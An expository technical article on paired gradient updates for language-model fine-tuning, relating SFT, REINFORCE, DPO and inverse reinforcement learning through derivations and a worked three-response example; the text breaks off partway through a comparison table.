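# Gradient estimators that contrast demonstrated or preferred responses with a model's own samples

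## What is trained, and what does the update do?

Developers can train a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. One response is an expert's demonstration or the response a human judge preferred, and the other usually comes from the model itself. Each training step, called a *paired update*, raises the log-probability of the demonstrated or preferred response and lowers that of the other, or does the same to the rewards that a separate scoring function gives them. Paired updates combine supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates demonstrations, with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own output.

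### The model as a policy

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt x and the tokens so far, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A response y made of the tokens u_1, …, u_m therefore has the probability

π(y|x) = π(u_1|x) · π(u_2|x, u_1) · … · π(u_m|x, u_1, …, u_{m−1}).

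In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. Here the action is a whole response, and the policy is π(y|x). The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If the three tokens of a short response have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.09 and log-probability −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41.

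Computing log π(y|x) for an existing response is fast because one pass through the network gives the probabilities of all its tokens, whereas the model must sample a new response token by token (Han and Hu, 2026, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*). Summing over all possible responses is infeasible. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*), so there are more than 10^510 sequences of 100 tokens. Training methods replace such sums with averages over a few samples.

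An example from Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, is small enough to write out in full. There is one prompt and there are three possible responses, y1, y2 and y3. A fixed earlier model, the *reference model* π_ref, gives each of them probability 1/3. The expert's only demonstration is y3. To train anything, the example also needs parameters, and the simplest choice is one number per response, z1, z2 and z3, with

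π(y_i|x) = exp(z_i) / (exp(z1) + exp(z2) + exp(z3)).

Training starts at the reference model, where all three numbers are zero.

### The score

The *score* of a response y to a prompt x is the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's parameters θ, written ∇_θ log π(y|x). It has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the log-probability changes as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters a small step along the score makes y more likely. Since the log-probability is a sum over tokens, so is the score.

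The score has an average of zero over the model's own samples. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, prove this in one line, starting from the rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇ log π = ∇π / π:

Σ_y π(y|x) ∇_θ log π(y|x) = Σ_y ∇_θ π(y|x) = ∇_θ 1 = 0.

The probabilities have to add up to one, so any gain for one response is a loss for others. In the three-response example, the score of y_i has the entry 1 − π(y_i|x) in its own place and −π(y_j|x) in the place of each other response y_j. At the start of training the three scores are

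- y1: (2/3, −1/3, −1/3)
- y2: (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3)
- y3: (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3)

and they add up to zero.

### Supervised fine-tuning and REINFORCE

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrated responses. The gradient of this objective is the average of the responses' scores. In the example, an SFT step adds η · (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3) to the parameters, where η is the *step size*, the factor that multiplies the gradient. The responses y1 and y2 lose probability only because y3 gains it. SFT has no explicit term for the model's own samples.

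Reinforcement learning starts from a *reward* r(x, y), a number that rates a response. It may come from a program, as in *ARCA* (2026), where the reward can be the share of unit tests that a piece of code passes, or from a second network that has learned to predict human judgements. The aim is a high expected reward, J(θ) = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y). Differentiating and applying the logarithm rule again gives

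∇J(θ) = Σ_y r(x, y) ∇_θ π(y|x) = average over y ~ π of [ r(x, y) ∇_θ log π(y|x) ].

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own samples, so we can estimate it by sampling a response and multiplying its score by its reward. This is the simplest policy gradient. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced it for networks of randomly firing units and called it REINFORCE, for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". In today's terms, the nonnegative factor is the step size, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a constant called a baseline, and the characteristic eligibility is the score. Williams proved that, with one step size for all parameters, the average update is the step size times the gradient of expected reward.

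A language model usually receives a reward only after it completes a response. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that it may therefore be more appropriate to treat the whole response, rather than each token, as a single action.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) writes both SFT and REINFORCE as an average of scores, each multiplied by a coefficient. SFT uses expert responses, each with a coefficient of 1, while REINFORCE uses the model's own responses, with the reward as the coefficient. In the same template, a paired update that acts on the policy uses both sources, with a coefficient of +1 for the demonstrated response and −1 for the model's sample.

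### Bias and variance

A *gradient estimator* approximates the exact gradient from a few samples. Its *bias* is the difference between its average over many repetitions and the exact gradient. Its *variance* measures how widely individual estimates scatter around that average. Mohamed and colleagues prefer unbiased estimators because the standard convergence guarantees for stochastic optimisation rely on them, and low-variance estimators because they allow larger steps and therefore potentially fewer steps.

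If all three responses in the example earn a reward of 1, the expected reward is 1 under every policy, so the exact gradient is zero. REINFORCE with one sample still returns one of the three scores above, none of which is zero. These estimates average to zero, so they are unbiased, but each step moves the parameters needlessly. Subtracting a baseline of 1 from the reward makes every estimate exactly zero. A baseline b causes no bias as long as it does not depend on the sampled response, because it contributes only b times the average score, which is zero. Common choices are a running average of past rewards, which Ahmadian and colleagues describe, and the mean reward of the other responses sampled for the same prompt.

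Other techniques reduce variance but introduce some bias. A training run often uses *stale samples*, which the model produced before its latest parameter changes. The usual correction multiplies each term by the ratio of the response's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that produced it. For a long response, this ratio is a product of many factors and can vary by several orders of magnitude, and a few samples then dominate the average. Han and Hu describe the common remedies, which use a separate ratio for each token and clip it to a narrow range around 1, reducing the variance but adding bias. Even without clipping, an estimator with per-token ratios targets a surrogate that approximates the expected reward only when the current model is close to the one that produced the samples.

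### Staying close to a reference model

A policy that pursues reward alone may drift towards text on which the reward is no longer a good guide, or collapse onto a few high-reward answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give both as reasons for a penalty on distance from the reference model. The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

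D_KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. In the three-response example, a policy that always answers y3 has a divergence of log 3, or about 1.10, from the uniform reference. The order of the arguments matters. SFT also minimises a KL divergence, but one from the expert's distribution to the model's, with the expert in first place.

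The *KL-regularised objective* is the expected reward minus the penalty:

average over y ~ π of r(x, y) − β D_KL(π‖π_ref).

The constant β > 0 sets the price of straying; some papers write λ for it. If π may be any distribution at all, the objective has a unique maximiser,

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) consists of rewriting the objective as

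β log Z(x) − β D_KL(π‖π_r).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is largest, at zero, exactly when π = π_r.

The optimal policy reweights the reference model, and β controls how sharply. If two responses' rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the higher-reward response over the other by about 1.1 when β = 10, 2.7 when β = 1, and 22,000 when β = 0.1. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

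Rafailov and colleagues read the same formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The term with Z(x) cannot be computed in practice, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards. Dropping it leaves the *implicit reward*, β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ). Any policy, trained or not, has an implicit reward as long as the reference model gives positive probability to every response the policy can produce. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives back the same policy, with Z(x) = 1. A language model and a reference model can therefore together replace a separate reward model.

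### From rewards to preferences

When the data consist of human choices between two responses, something has to connect the choices to rewards. The standard link is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that a judge prefers y to y′ is

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), with σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)).

The difference inside the brackets is the *margin*. A margin of 0 gives the preferred response a 50% chance of being chosen, a margin of 1 gives it 73%, and a margin of 2 gives it 88%. This probability depends only on the margin, so the implicit reward is enough to compute it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, puts the implicit reward into this formula and adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Each step follows the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one, multiplied by a weight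 that is larger when the implicit reward ranks the two in the wrong order.

### The paired update and its two forms

Demonstrations come without a judge or a rejected response, so for each prompt x with demonstrated response y, the model samples its own response ỹ to complete the pair. The paired update is the gradient at y minus the gradient at ỹ. Li and colleagues derive this update from a maximum-likelihood problem and give two forms of it, which take the gradients of different quantities.

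In the *reward form* there is a separate reward model r_φ with its own parameters φ, and the step is

φ ← φ + η · (1/β) · [ ∇_φ r_φ(x, y) − ∇_φ r_φ(x, ỹ) ].

This update changes only the rewards. A reinforcement-learning step then trains the policy on the new reward, and the two steps can alternate. The approach is a form of *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which infers a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would be near-optimal. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses a single objective for both steps, the average reward of the expert's responses minus the average reward of the model's. The reward model's parameters change to increase this difference, and the policy's parameters change to reduce it.

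*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) keeps the reward separate because neither the probability of a demonstrated answer nor its gradient is practical to compute. The models write out a chain of reasoning before answering, but the demonstrations contain only answers, so the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. A reward model avoids this sum because it needs only the question and the answer.

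In the *policy form* the implicit reward takes the place of r_φ, and the step acts on the language model directly:

θ ← θ + η · [ ∇_θ log π(y|x) − ∇_θ log π(ỹ|x) ].

The reference model drops out because it does not depend on θ, and the β in the implicit reward cancels the 1/β in front, leaving a difference of two scores. According to Li and colleagues, this form needs no more memory than SFT and takes as long as SFT plus the time to generate the samples. The reward form has to hold a second model in memory and takes roughly as long as two SFT runs plus generation.

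The three-response example shows the difference between the forms. Suppose the model first samples y1. In the policy form, the score of y3 minus the score of y1 is (−1, 0, 1), so z3 rises, z1 falls and z2 does not change. With a step size of 0.3, the probabilities move from one third each to about 0.24 for y1, 0.32 for y2 and 0.44 for y3. In the reward form, with a table of three rewards in place of a network, the gradient is (−1, 0, 1)/β. The reward of y3 rises and that of y1 falls, but all three probabilities remain at 1/3 until the policy's own training step. If the model samples y3 instead, the two gradients cancel and nothing changes in either form.

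## Where does the difference of two gradients come from?

The paired update estimates the gradient of the log-likelihood of the expert's responses under a policy defined by a reward. The demonstrated response appears in the update because the policy should make it likely. The probabilities of all responses must add up to one, so each is divided by a normalising sum. That sum also depends on the reward, and the model's sample is used to estimate its contribution to the gradient.

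### A reward that makes the demonstrations likely

With no rejected responses to learn from, Li and colleagues judge a reward by the policy it leads to. Every reward r_φ has an optimal policy, the maximiser of the KL-regularised objective, and they look for the reward whose optimal policy gives the expert's responses the highest probability. The problem has two levels:

- *Upper level*: choose φ to maximise ℓ(φ), the average of log π_φ(y|x) over prompts x and expert responses y.
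- *Lower level*: π_φ is the policy π that maximises the average of r_φ(x, ỹ) over ỹ ~ π, minus β D_KL(π‖π_ref).

The upper level is the SFT objective with a different set of parameters. These parameters determine the rewards, which then determine the probabilities, whereas the parameters in SFT determine the probabilities directly.

In their tutorial, Zeng and colleagues arrive at the same problem from discrete choice theory, which researchers first used to describe how people tell stimuli apart and choose between means of transport. In this model, the expert picks one response from all possible responses, favours those with a high reward, and incurs a penalty for departing from a default policy, π_ref. Fitting φ means estimating the reward that best explains the expert's choices. Zeng and colleagues note that the model is limited by its assumption of complete information about the available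 responses.

In a two-level problem, the upper-level gradient depends on how the lower-level solution changes with φ. Computing that change typically requires second derivatives, which Li and colleagues consider too computationally intensive for language models. This problem doesn't require them because its lower level has a known solution.

### The derivation

Applied to r_φ, the formula for the optimal policy reads

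π_φ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r_φ(x, y)/β ) / Z_φ(x), with Z_φ(x) = Σ_y′ π_ref(y′|x) exp( r_φ(x, y′)/β ).

Taking logarithms splits it into three terms:

log π_φ(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r_φ(x, y)/β − log Z_φ(x).

The first term does not depend on φ, so its gradient is zero. The gradient of the second is (1/β) ∇_φ r_φ(x, y). The third needs the logarithm rule again, followed by the chain rule inside the sum:

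∇_φ log Z_φ(x) = Σ_y′ [ π_ref(y′|x) exp( r_φ(x, y′)/β ) / Z_φ(x) ] · (1/β) ∇_φ r_φ(x, y′).

The factor in square brackets is π_φ(y′|x), so

∇_φ log Z_φ(x) = (1/β) Σ_y′ π_φ(y′|x) ∇_φ r_φ(x, y′).

A sum over far too many responses to list has become an average over the policy's own responses, and a few samples are enough to estimate an average. Putting the terms together and averaging over the expert's data gives

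∇ℓ(φ) = (1/β) · average over y ~ π_E, ỹ ~ π_φ of [ ∇_φ r_φ(x, y) − ∇_φ r_φ(x, ỹ) ],

where π_E is the expert's distribution over responses. One demonstration and one sample make an unbiased estimate of this gradient, provided that the sample comes from π_φ, the optimal policy for the current reward. Samples from another policy estimate a different average, and the result is generally biased.

The gradient is zero when the reward's gradient has the same average over expert responses as over model samples. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the length of a response or the number of polite phrases, its gradient with respect to the weights is the list of feature values. Training then stops when each feature has the same average over the model's responses as over the expert's, although the responses may still differ in other ways.

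### The first step in the example

Take β = 1 and a reward table with one entry for each of the three responses, all starting at zero. A reward of zero everywhere leaves the optimal policy equal to the reference model, so each response has probability 1/3. The gradient of the reward of y_i with respect to the table is 1 in the i-th place and 0 elsewhere. The demonstration y3 therefore contributes (0, 0, 1), the average over model samples is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the gradient is

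(0, 0, 1) − (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3).

After a step of size 1 these three numbers are the new rewards. The optimal policy for them gives y3 the probability

e^(2/3) / ( e^(2/3) + 2e^(−1/3) ) ≈ 0.58,

up from 0.33, and leaves about 0.21 for each of the others. The log-probability of the demonstration rises from −1.10 to −0.55.

With a single sample in place of the exact average, the estimate is (−1, 0, 1), (0, −1, 1) or (0, 0, 0), depending on whether the model produces y1, y2 or y3. Each estimate has probability 1/3, and their average is the exact gradient. A single estimate can be far from it. If the model produces y1, for example, a step of size 1 raises the probability of y3 to 0.67 and lowers that of y1 to 0.09.

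Repeating the exact step takes y3 to 0.72 and then to 0.80. The steps shrink because the gradient's entry for y3 is 1 − π(y3|x), but they never stop, and the probability of y3 creeps towards 1 while its reward pulls away from the others without limit. Li and colleagues report a milder solution to the same example, in which y3 ends with probability

e^(R/β) / ( 2 + e^(R/β) ),

and they count this as an advantage over SFT, whose optimum puts all the probability on y3. Their solution assumes that every reward lies between 0 and R. With β = 1 the formula gives 0.58 for R = 1, 0.79 for R = 2 and 0.9999 for R = 10. The milder policy is thus a consequence of the cap on rewards, which the two-level problem does not itself impose.

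The constant β appears twice in a reward step, in the factor 1/β in front of the gradient and in the exponent r/β of the optimal policy. In the first step above, the log-odds of y3 over y1 grow by η/β². With η = 1, they grow by 1 when β = 1 but by 4 when β = 0.5, which raises the probability of y3 from 0.33 to 0.96. A step size that works for one value of β can therefore be far too large for a smaller one.

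### An equivalent max–min problem

Lemma 3.1 of Li and colleagues restates the two-level problem in a form that suggests an algorithm. The KL-regularised objective equals β log Z_φ(x) − β D_KL(π‖π_φ), so its largest value over all policies is β log Z_φ(x). Dividing by β gives

log Z_φ(x) = max over π of { average over ỹ ~ π of r_φ(x, ỹ)/β − D_KL(π‖π_ref) }.

This expression can replace log Z_φ(x) in the log-likelihood. The minus sign in front turns the maximum into a minimum, and the term log π_ref(y|x) drops out because φ does not affect it. The result is

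max over φ, min over π, of the average of [ ( r_φ(x, y) − r_φ(x, ỹ) )/β + D_KL(π‖π_ref) ],

with y from the expert and ỹ from π. The example confirms the arithmetic. At the start the rewards and the divergence are all zero, so the bracket is zero. After one step and a new optimal policy it is 0.55, and adding the dropped term, log(1/3) = −1.10, gives the log-likelihood of −0.55 found above.

For a fixed policy, the gradient of the bracket with respect to φ is the paired update, since the KL term does not contain φ. For a fixed reward, minimising over π is ordinary KL-regularised reinforcement learning. An algorithm can alternate between these two steps without having to differentiate through the policy's optimisation.

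This works only if the policy is updated as the rewards change. If the policy stays uniform in the example, the bracket is a linear function of the rewards, so every further step adds the same (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3) and the rewards keep diverging at a constant rate. A second such step raises the optimal policy's probability for y3 to 0.79, compared with 0.72 for a step with an updated policy. Zeng and colleagues note in their tutorial that the objective is unbounded when the reward difference enters it linearly. They suggest passing the difference through a function such as log σ, which flattens out for large margins and gives each pair its own weight.

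The tutorial also covers finite data sets, where an average over the available demonstrations replaces the average over π_E. As the number of demonstrations grows, the solutions of this version approach those of the original problem.

### From rewards to log-ratios

The reward can also disappear from the formula. It differs from the implicit reward of π_φ only by β log Z_φ(x), which both responses in a pair share, so the implicit reward can take its place in the update. This gives Lemma 3.2 of Li and colleagues:

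∇ℓ(φ) = average of [ ∇_φ log( π_φ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − ∇_φ log( π_φ(ỹ|x)/π_ref(ỹ|x) ) ].

So far, only the notation has changed. The parameters φ still belong to a reward, and π_φ is still the optimal policy for that reward. To get an algorithm without a reward model, Li and colleagues replace π_φ with the language model π_θ, whose parameters set its probabilities directly.

This replacement removes the lower level of the problem, because any language model is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward. No reinforcement learning is therefore needed after a step, and fresh samples from the model come from the right distribution. The replacement also makes the role of the sampled term less obvious, because a language model's score averages to zero over its own samples.

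### The two algorithms

*Reward-learning fine-tuning* (RFT) follows the max–min problem and keeps a separate reward model:

```
Input: reward parameters φ, policy π, step size η,
       number of rounds T, inner steps per round K

repeat T times:
    draw K prompts x_k, each with an expert response y_k
    for each x_k, sample a response ỹ_k from π
    for k = 1, ..., K:
        g ← (1/β) · [ ∇_φ r_φ(x_k, y_k) − ∇_φ r_φ(x_k, ỹ_k) ]
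        φ ← φ + η · g
    π ← the policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( r_φ(x, y)/β )
```

The last line is easy to carry out exactly with three responses but impossible with a language model, so in practice it is approximated by running REINFORCE or a similar method. The resulting policy is only approximately optimal, which is one source of bias in the next round. In their experiments, Li and colleagues used a single round, training the reward model on the whole data set and then training the policy once.

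*Implicit reward-learning fine-tuning* (IRFT) uses the log-ratios and updates the language model itself:

```
Input: model parameters θ, step size η,
       number of rounds T, inner steps per round K

repeat T times:
    θ_start ← θ
    draw K prompts x_k, each with an expert response y_k
    for each x_k, sample a response ỹ_k from the model with parameters θ_start
    for k = 1, ..., K:
        g ← ∇_θ log( π_θ(y_k|x_k)/π_ref(y_k|x_k) )
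            − ∇_θ log( π_θ(ỹ_k|x_k)/π_ref(ỹ_k|x_k) )
        θ ← θ + η · g
Output: θ
```

Both algorithms generate all of a round's samples at its start, because generation is slow. In IRFT, only the first inner step uses samples from the current model. Later steps use samples from an older model, so their gradient estimates are biased. Li and colleagues prove that the method still approaches a stationary point when the number of rounds is large and the step size is suitably small. Setting K = 1 removes the bias but requires generating new responses for every step. According to Li and colleagues, using a single round for all of training is equivalent to one iteration of self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which other researchers had derived from a two-player game.

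Li and colleagues ran IRFT with one change from the listing. Standard software differentiates a loss function and does not accept a hand-written gradient as easily, so they gave it the log-sigmoid of the margin, which is the difference between the two log-ratios. The gradient for each pair has the same direction as in the listing, but its length depends on the margin.

### Predecessors of the update

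The derivation works for any model, not just a language model, whose probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a learned score, possibly multiplied by a fixed reference. The gradient of the log-likelihood is then the score's gradient on the data minus the average of that gradient over the model's own samples. Researchers have derived this difference several times.

Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, derived it for networks of units that switch on and off at random. Each pair of units i and j has a connection strength w_ij, and each overall state of the network has an energy, which is low when units with strong positive connections are on together. At equilibrium the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−energy/temperature), so the negative energy corresponds to the reward and the temperature to β. The learning rule is

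Δw_ij = ε ( p_ij − p′_ij ).

Here p_ij is the probability that both units are on while the visible units are fixed to the data, p′_ij is the same probability while the network runs freely, and ε is the step size. The rule minimises the KL divergence from the data's distribution to the model's, as SFT does. The network has to reach equilibrium before either probability can be measured, and Ackley and colleagues described their algorithm as very slow. RFT has a similar drawback, because its samples are valid only once the policy is optimal for the current reward. The encyclopedia article *Boltzmann machine* describes an extension to conditional distributions, which is closer to a language model that answers a prompt.

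*Discriminative Training Methods for Hidden Markov Models* (Collins, 2002) used a version without random sampling to train a program that labels each word of a sentence with its part of speech. The score of a labelling is a weighted sum of features, such as how often a word carries a given label. For each training sentence, the algorithm finds the labelling with the highest score. If that labelling is wrong, the algorithm adds the features of the correct labelling to the weights and subtracts the features of the one it found. For example, if it labels "saw" as a noun in "the man saw the dog", the weight for "saw" as a verb rises by 1 and the weight for "saw" as a noun falls by 1. The weights for the surrounding label sequences change in the same way. If the labelling is correct, the weights don't change, just as the two gradients cancel when the model samples the demonstrated response.

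This algorithm, the *structured perceptron*, is the reward form of the paired update for a linear reward, except that it uses the model's highest-scoring response instead of a random one. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the response with the highest reward, so the paired update gives the same contrast apart from the factor 1/β. Collins proved a bound on the number of training mistakes when some set of weights separates every correct labelling from all the incorrect ones by a margin. The bound does not depend on the number of possible labellings, which matters because that number grows exponentially with sentence length. In his experiments, the method made 11.9% fewer labelling errors than a maximum-entropy model.

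Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brought the exponential form to IRL, where many rewards explain the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere. In an extended abstract with the same title, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey resolve this ambiguity by choosing the highest-entropy (most spread out) distribution over courses of action whose average features match the expert's. That distribution is exponential in a weighted sum of the features. When each action has only one possible outcome, as in text generation, where a chosen token extends the text, the gradient for the reward weights is the demonstrated feature average minus the model's. They applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from Pittsburgh taxis to learn which routes drivers prefer. Maximising entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence from a uniform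 reference model, so the modern problem generalises theirs by allowing any reference.

The max–min form has a close precedent in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016). The paper starts from a problem in which a cost, the negative of a reward, should be low for the expert and high for other policies, while the policy minimises its own cost and earns a bonus for entropy. Reversing the signs and replacing the entropy bonus with the KL penalty gives Lemma 3.1. Ho and Ermon proved that if the cost can be any function, the resulting policy visits states and chooses actions exactly as often as the expert does. They also pointed out that this is a poor aim with limited data, because the policy would never do anything absent from the demonstrations. The same happens in the three-response example when its rewards have no cap.

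Their practical algorithm, GAIL, replaces the reward model with a *discriminator*, a classifier D that estimates the probability that an action came from the policy and not from the expert. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) gives its training step as the gradient of log D on policy samples plus the gradient of log(1 − D) on expert samples. If D = σ(−r) for some reward r, then for a demonstration y and a sample ỹ this equals

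D(x, y) ∇r(x, y) − ( 1 − D(x, ỹ) ) ∇r(x, ỹ).

The gradient is again a difference of two reward gradients, but each has a weight between 0 and 1 that is large when the discriminator misclassifies its response.

The two-level problem comes from maximum-likelihood IRL. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) posed it in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* for sequences of states and actions, with an entropy bonus in the lower level, and tested their algorithm on simulated robots. Their gradient is the sum of reward gradients along an expert sequence minus the same sum along a sequence from the policy, with later actions discounted. For rewards that are linear in features, they proved that the problem is the mathematical dual of maximum-entropy IRL and that any point with zero gradient is a global optimum. The guarantee of a global optimum does not extend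 to neural reward models.

Earlier IRL methods solved the whole reinforcement-learning problem again after every change to the reward. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues instead alternate one policy-improvement step with one reward step. This takes much less computation, but the samples come from a policy that lags behind the optimal one. To keep the lag small, they let the policy converge faster than the reward. Li and colleagues adapt the formulation to language models by treating a whole response as one action and replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty for diverging from the reference model.

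## What does the sample term add when samples are fresh?

When the paired update acts directly on a language model, it equals SFT on average if the samples are fresh (drawn from the current model) and both terms have the same constant weight. The sampled term then averages to zero and only makes individual steps noisier. It has a systematic effect only when a method violates at least one of these two conditions, as most practical methods do.

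### The same step on average

As shown earlier, a model's score averages to zero over its own samples because the probabilities of all responses add up to one. The same is true of the next token's score after any given prefix (the prompt and the tokens so far), because the probabilities of the next token also add up to one. These averages stay zero if the score is multiplied by a constant or by a factor that depends only on the prompt or the demonstration.

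Write s(y) for the score ∇_θ log π(y|x). For a demonstration y and a fresh sample ỹ,

average over ỹ ~ π of [ s(y) − s(ỹ) ] = s(y) − 0 = s(y),

which is the SFT gradient. One might expect the sampled term to help a model recover from its own mistakes, because it trains on prefixes that the model wrote and SFT never visits. But the average push is zero at each of those prefixes as well.

In the three-response example, the parameters z1, z2 and z3 are *logits*, the numbers that a softmax turns into probabilities. The SFT gradient on them is a 1 in the place of the demonstrated response minus the three probabilities:

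(0, 0, 1) − (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3).

*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the same formula for each token of a language model, with the opposite sign because it differentiates a loss. If the model samples y1, the paired update subtracts that response's score, (1, 0, 0) − (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The probabilities cancel, leaving (−1, 0, 1).

This cancellation explains why the sample is redundant here. A reward model rates one response at a time, so training it requires estimating the normalising sum over all responses from samples. A softmax computes its normalising sum exactly, over three logits in the example and over the whole vocabulary at each token of a language model. In the example, the gradient of that sum's logarithm is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is already in the SFT gradient. The paired update cancels this exact value and replaces it with a one-sample estimate,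 which is (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1).

### The cost of the extra noise

At the start of training, the paired estimate is (−1, 0, 1), (0, −1, 1) or (0, 0, 0), each with probability 1/3. Its total variance, summed over the three entries, is the average squared length minus the squared length of the average:

(2 + 2 + 0)/3 − (1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9) = 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3.

SFT has no variance here because there is only one demonstration. With several demonstrations per prompt, SFT would have some variance, and the sample term's variance would add to it because the sample is independent of the demonstration. Averaging n samples per demonstration divides the added variance by n but requires generating n times as many samples.

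The noise grows relative to the gradient as training succeeds. Suppose y3 has reached probability 0.9 and the other two have 0.05 each. The SFT gradient has a squared length of 0.015, while the paired estimate has a variance of 0.185, about twelve times as much. The model samples y3 nine times out of ten, which leaves the parameters unchanged, and takes a full-sized step the rest of the time.

Noise also slows progress directly. With a step size of 1, the first paired step raises the log-probability of y3 from −1.10 to −0.41 with probability 2/3 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The average afterward is −0.64, compared with −0.55 after an SFT step. Because the log-probability is a concave function of the logits, adding zero-mean noise to a step can only lower the average log-probability.

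SFT and the paired update can train a model differently even when their expected gradients are equal. AdamW, which Zeng and colleagues name as the default optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's step by the typical recent size of that parameter's gradient. Noise increases this size and so shrinks the step. If an idealised optimiser of this kind started from the uniform policy, its average step would be proportional to (−1, −1, 1) for SFT and to (−0.58, −0.58, 0.82) for the paired update. Large batches average out much of the noise and make the two average steps more similar.

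### Self-contrastive estimation

Goodfellow (2014), in *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models*, proved the same equality for *noise-contrastive estimation*. This method fits a model π by training it to distinguish data from the samples of a noise distribution q. The model's estimate of the chance that an item y is data is

π(y) / ( π(y) + q(y) ).

If the noise looks nothing like the data, telling them apart is too easy and the model learns little. One remedy is to fit a preliminary model and use it as the noise. Goodfellow went further and copied the current model into the noise distribution q after every step, a method he called *self-contrastive estimation*.

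The gradient of the classifier's log-likelihood has one term for a data item y and another for a noise item ỹ:

- data: ∇ log[ π/(π + q) ] = ( 1 − π/(π + q) ) s(y) = ½ s(y)
- noise: ∇ log[ q/(π + q) ] = −( π/(π + q) ) s(ỹ) = −½ s(ỹ)

The last step in each line uses q = π. The terms sum to half of the paired update. The noise term averages to zero, which leaves half the log-likelihood gradient, and doubling the step size cancels the factor of one half.

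Goodfellow warns against setting q = π before differentiating, because the classifier's output would then be ½ for any parameters and the gradient would be zero. The copy has to stay fixed while the model's parameters vary. Because the model and its copy are identical at the start of each step, the objective always starts at −2 log 2, or about −1.39, so its value doesn't show whether training is making progress.

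Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022) give a shorter proof in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* that also covers models whose probabilities do not sum to one. It shows that the average over noise samples estimates the gradient of the log normalising sum. If the probabilities sum to e^b, the data term is weighted e^(−b) times as much as the noise term. A language model has b = 0, so the weights are equal.

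### SFT as a policy gradient

SFT can also be written as an average over the model's own samples. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, do this by multiplying and dividing by the model's probability. For a demonstration y*,

s(y*) = average over ỹ ~ π of [ ( 1[ỹ = y*] / π(ỹ|x) ) · s(ỹ) ],

where 1[ỹ = y*] is 1 if the sample matches the demonstration and 0 otherwise. This is the REINFORCE gradient for a reward of 1/π(y*|x) on an exact match and zero on everything else. In the example, y3 earns a reward of 3 at the start. If the expert has a whole distribution π_E over responses, the reward becomes π_E(ỹ|x)/π(ỹ|x). *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) derives such a ratio for training data that come partly from another policy.

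This reward always averages 1 over the model's samples. Including the sampled term, −s(ỹ), changes the coefficient of s(ỹ) from the reward to the reward minus 1. The term therefore subtracts a constant baseline equal to the mean reward and, like any constant baseline, leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

A baseline normally reduces variance, though, and here the sampled term increases it. In REINFORCE, the reward and the baseline multiply the score of the same sample, so they partly cancel. In the paired update, the demonstration comes from the data set and the baseline acts on an unrelated sample, so there is nothing to cancel. Four estimators with the same mean, (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3), show the difference at the start of the example:

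| Estimator | If the model samples y1 | If it samples y2 | If it samples y3 | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3) | (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3) | (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3) | 0 |
| Paired update | (−1, 0, 1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 2/3 |
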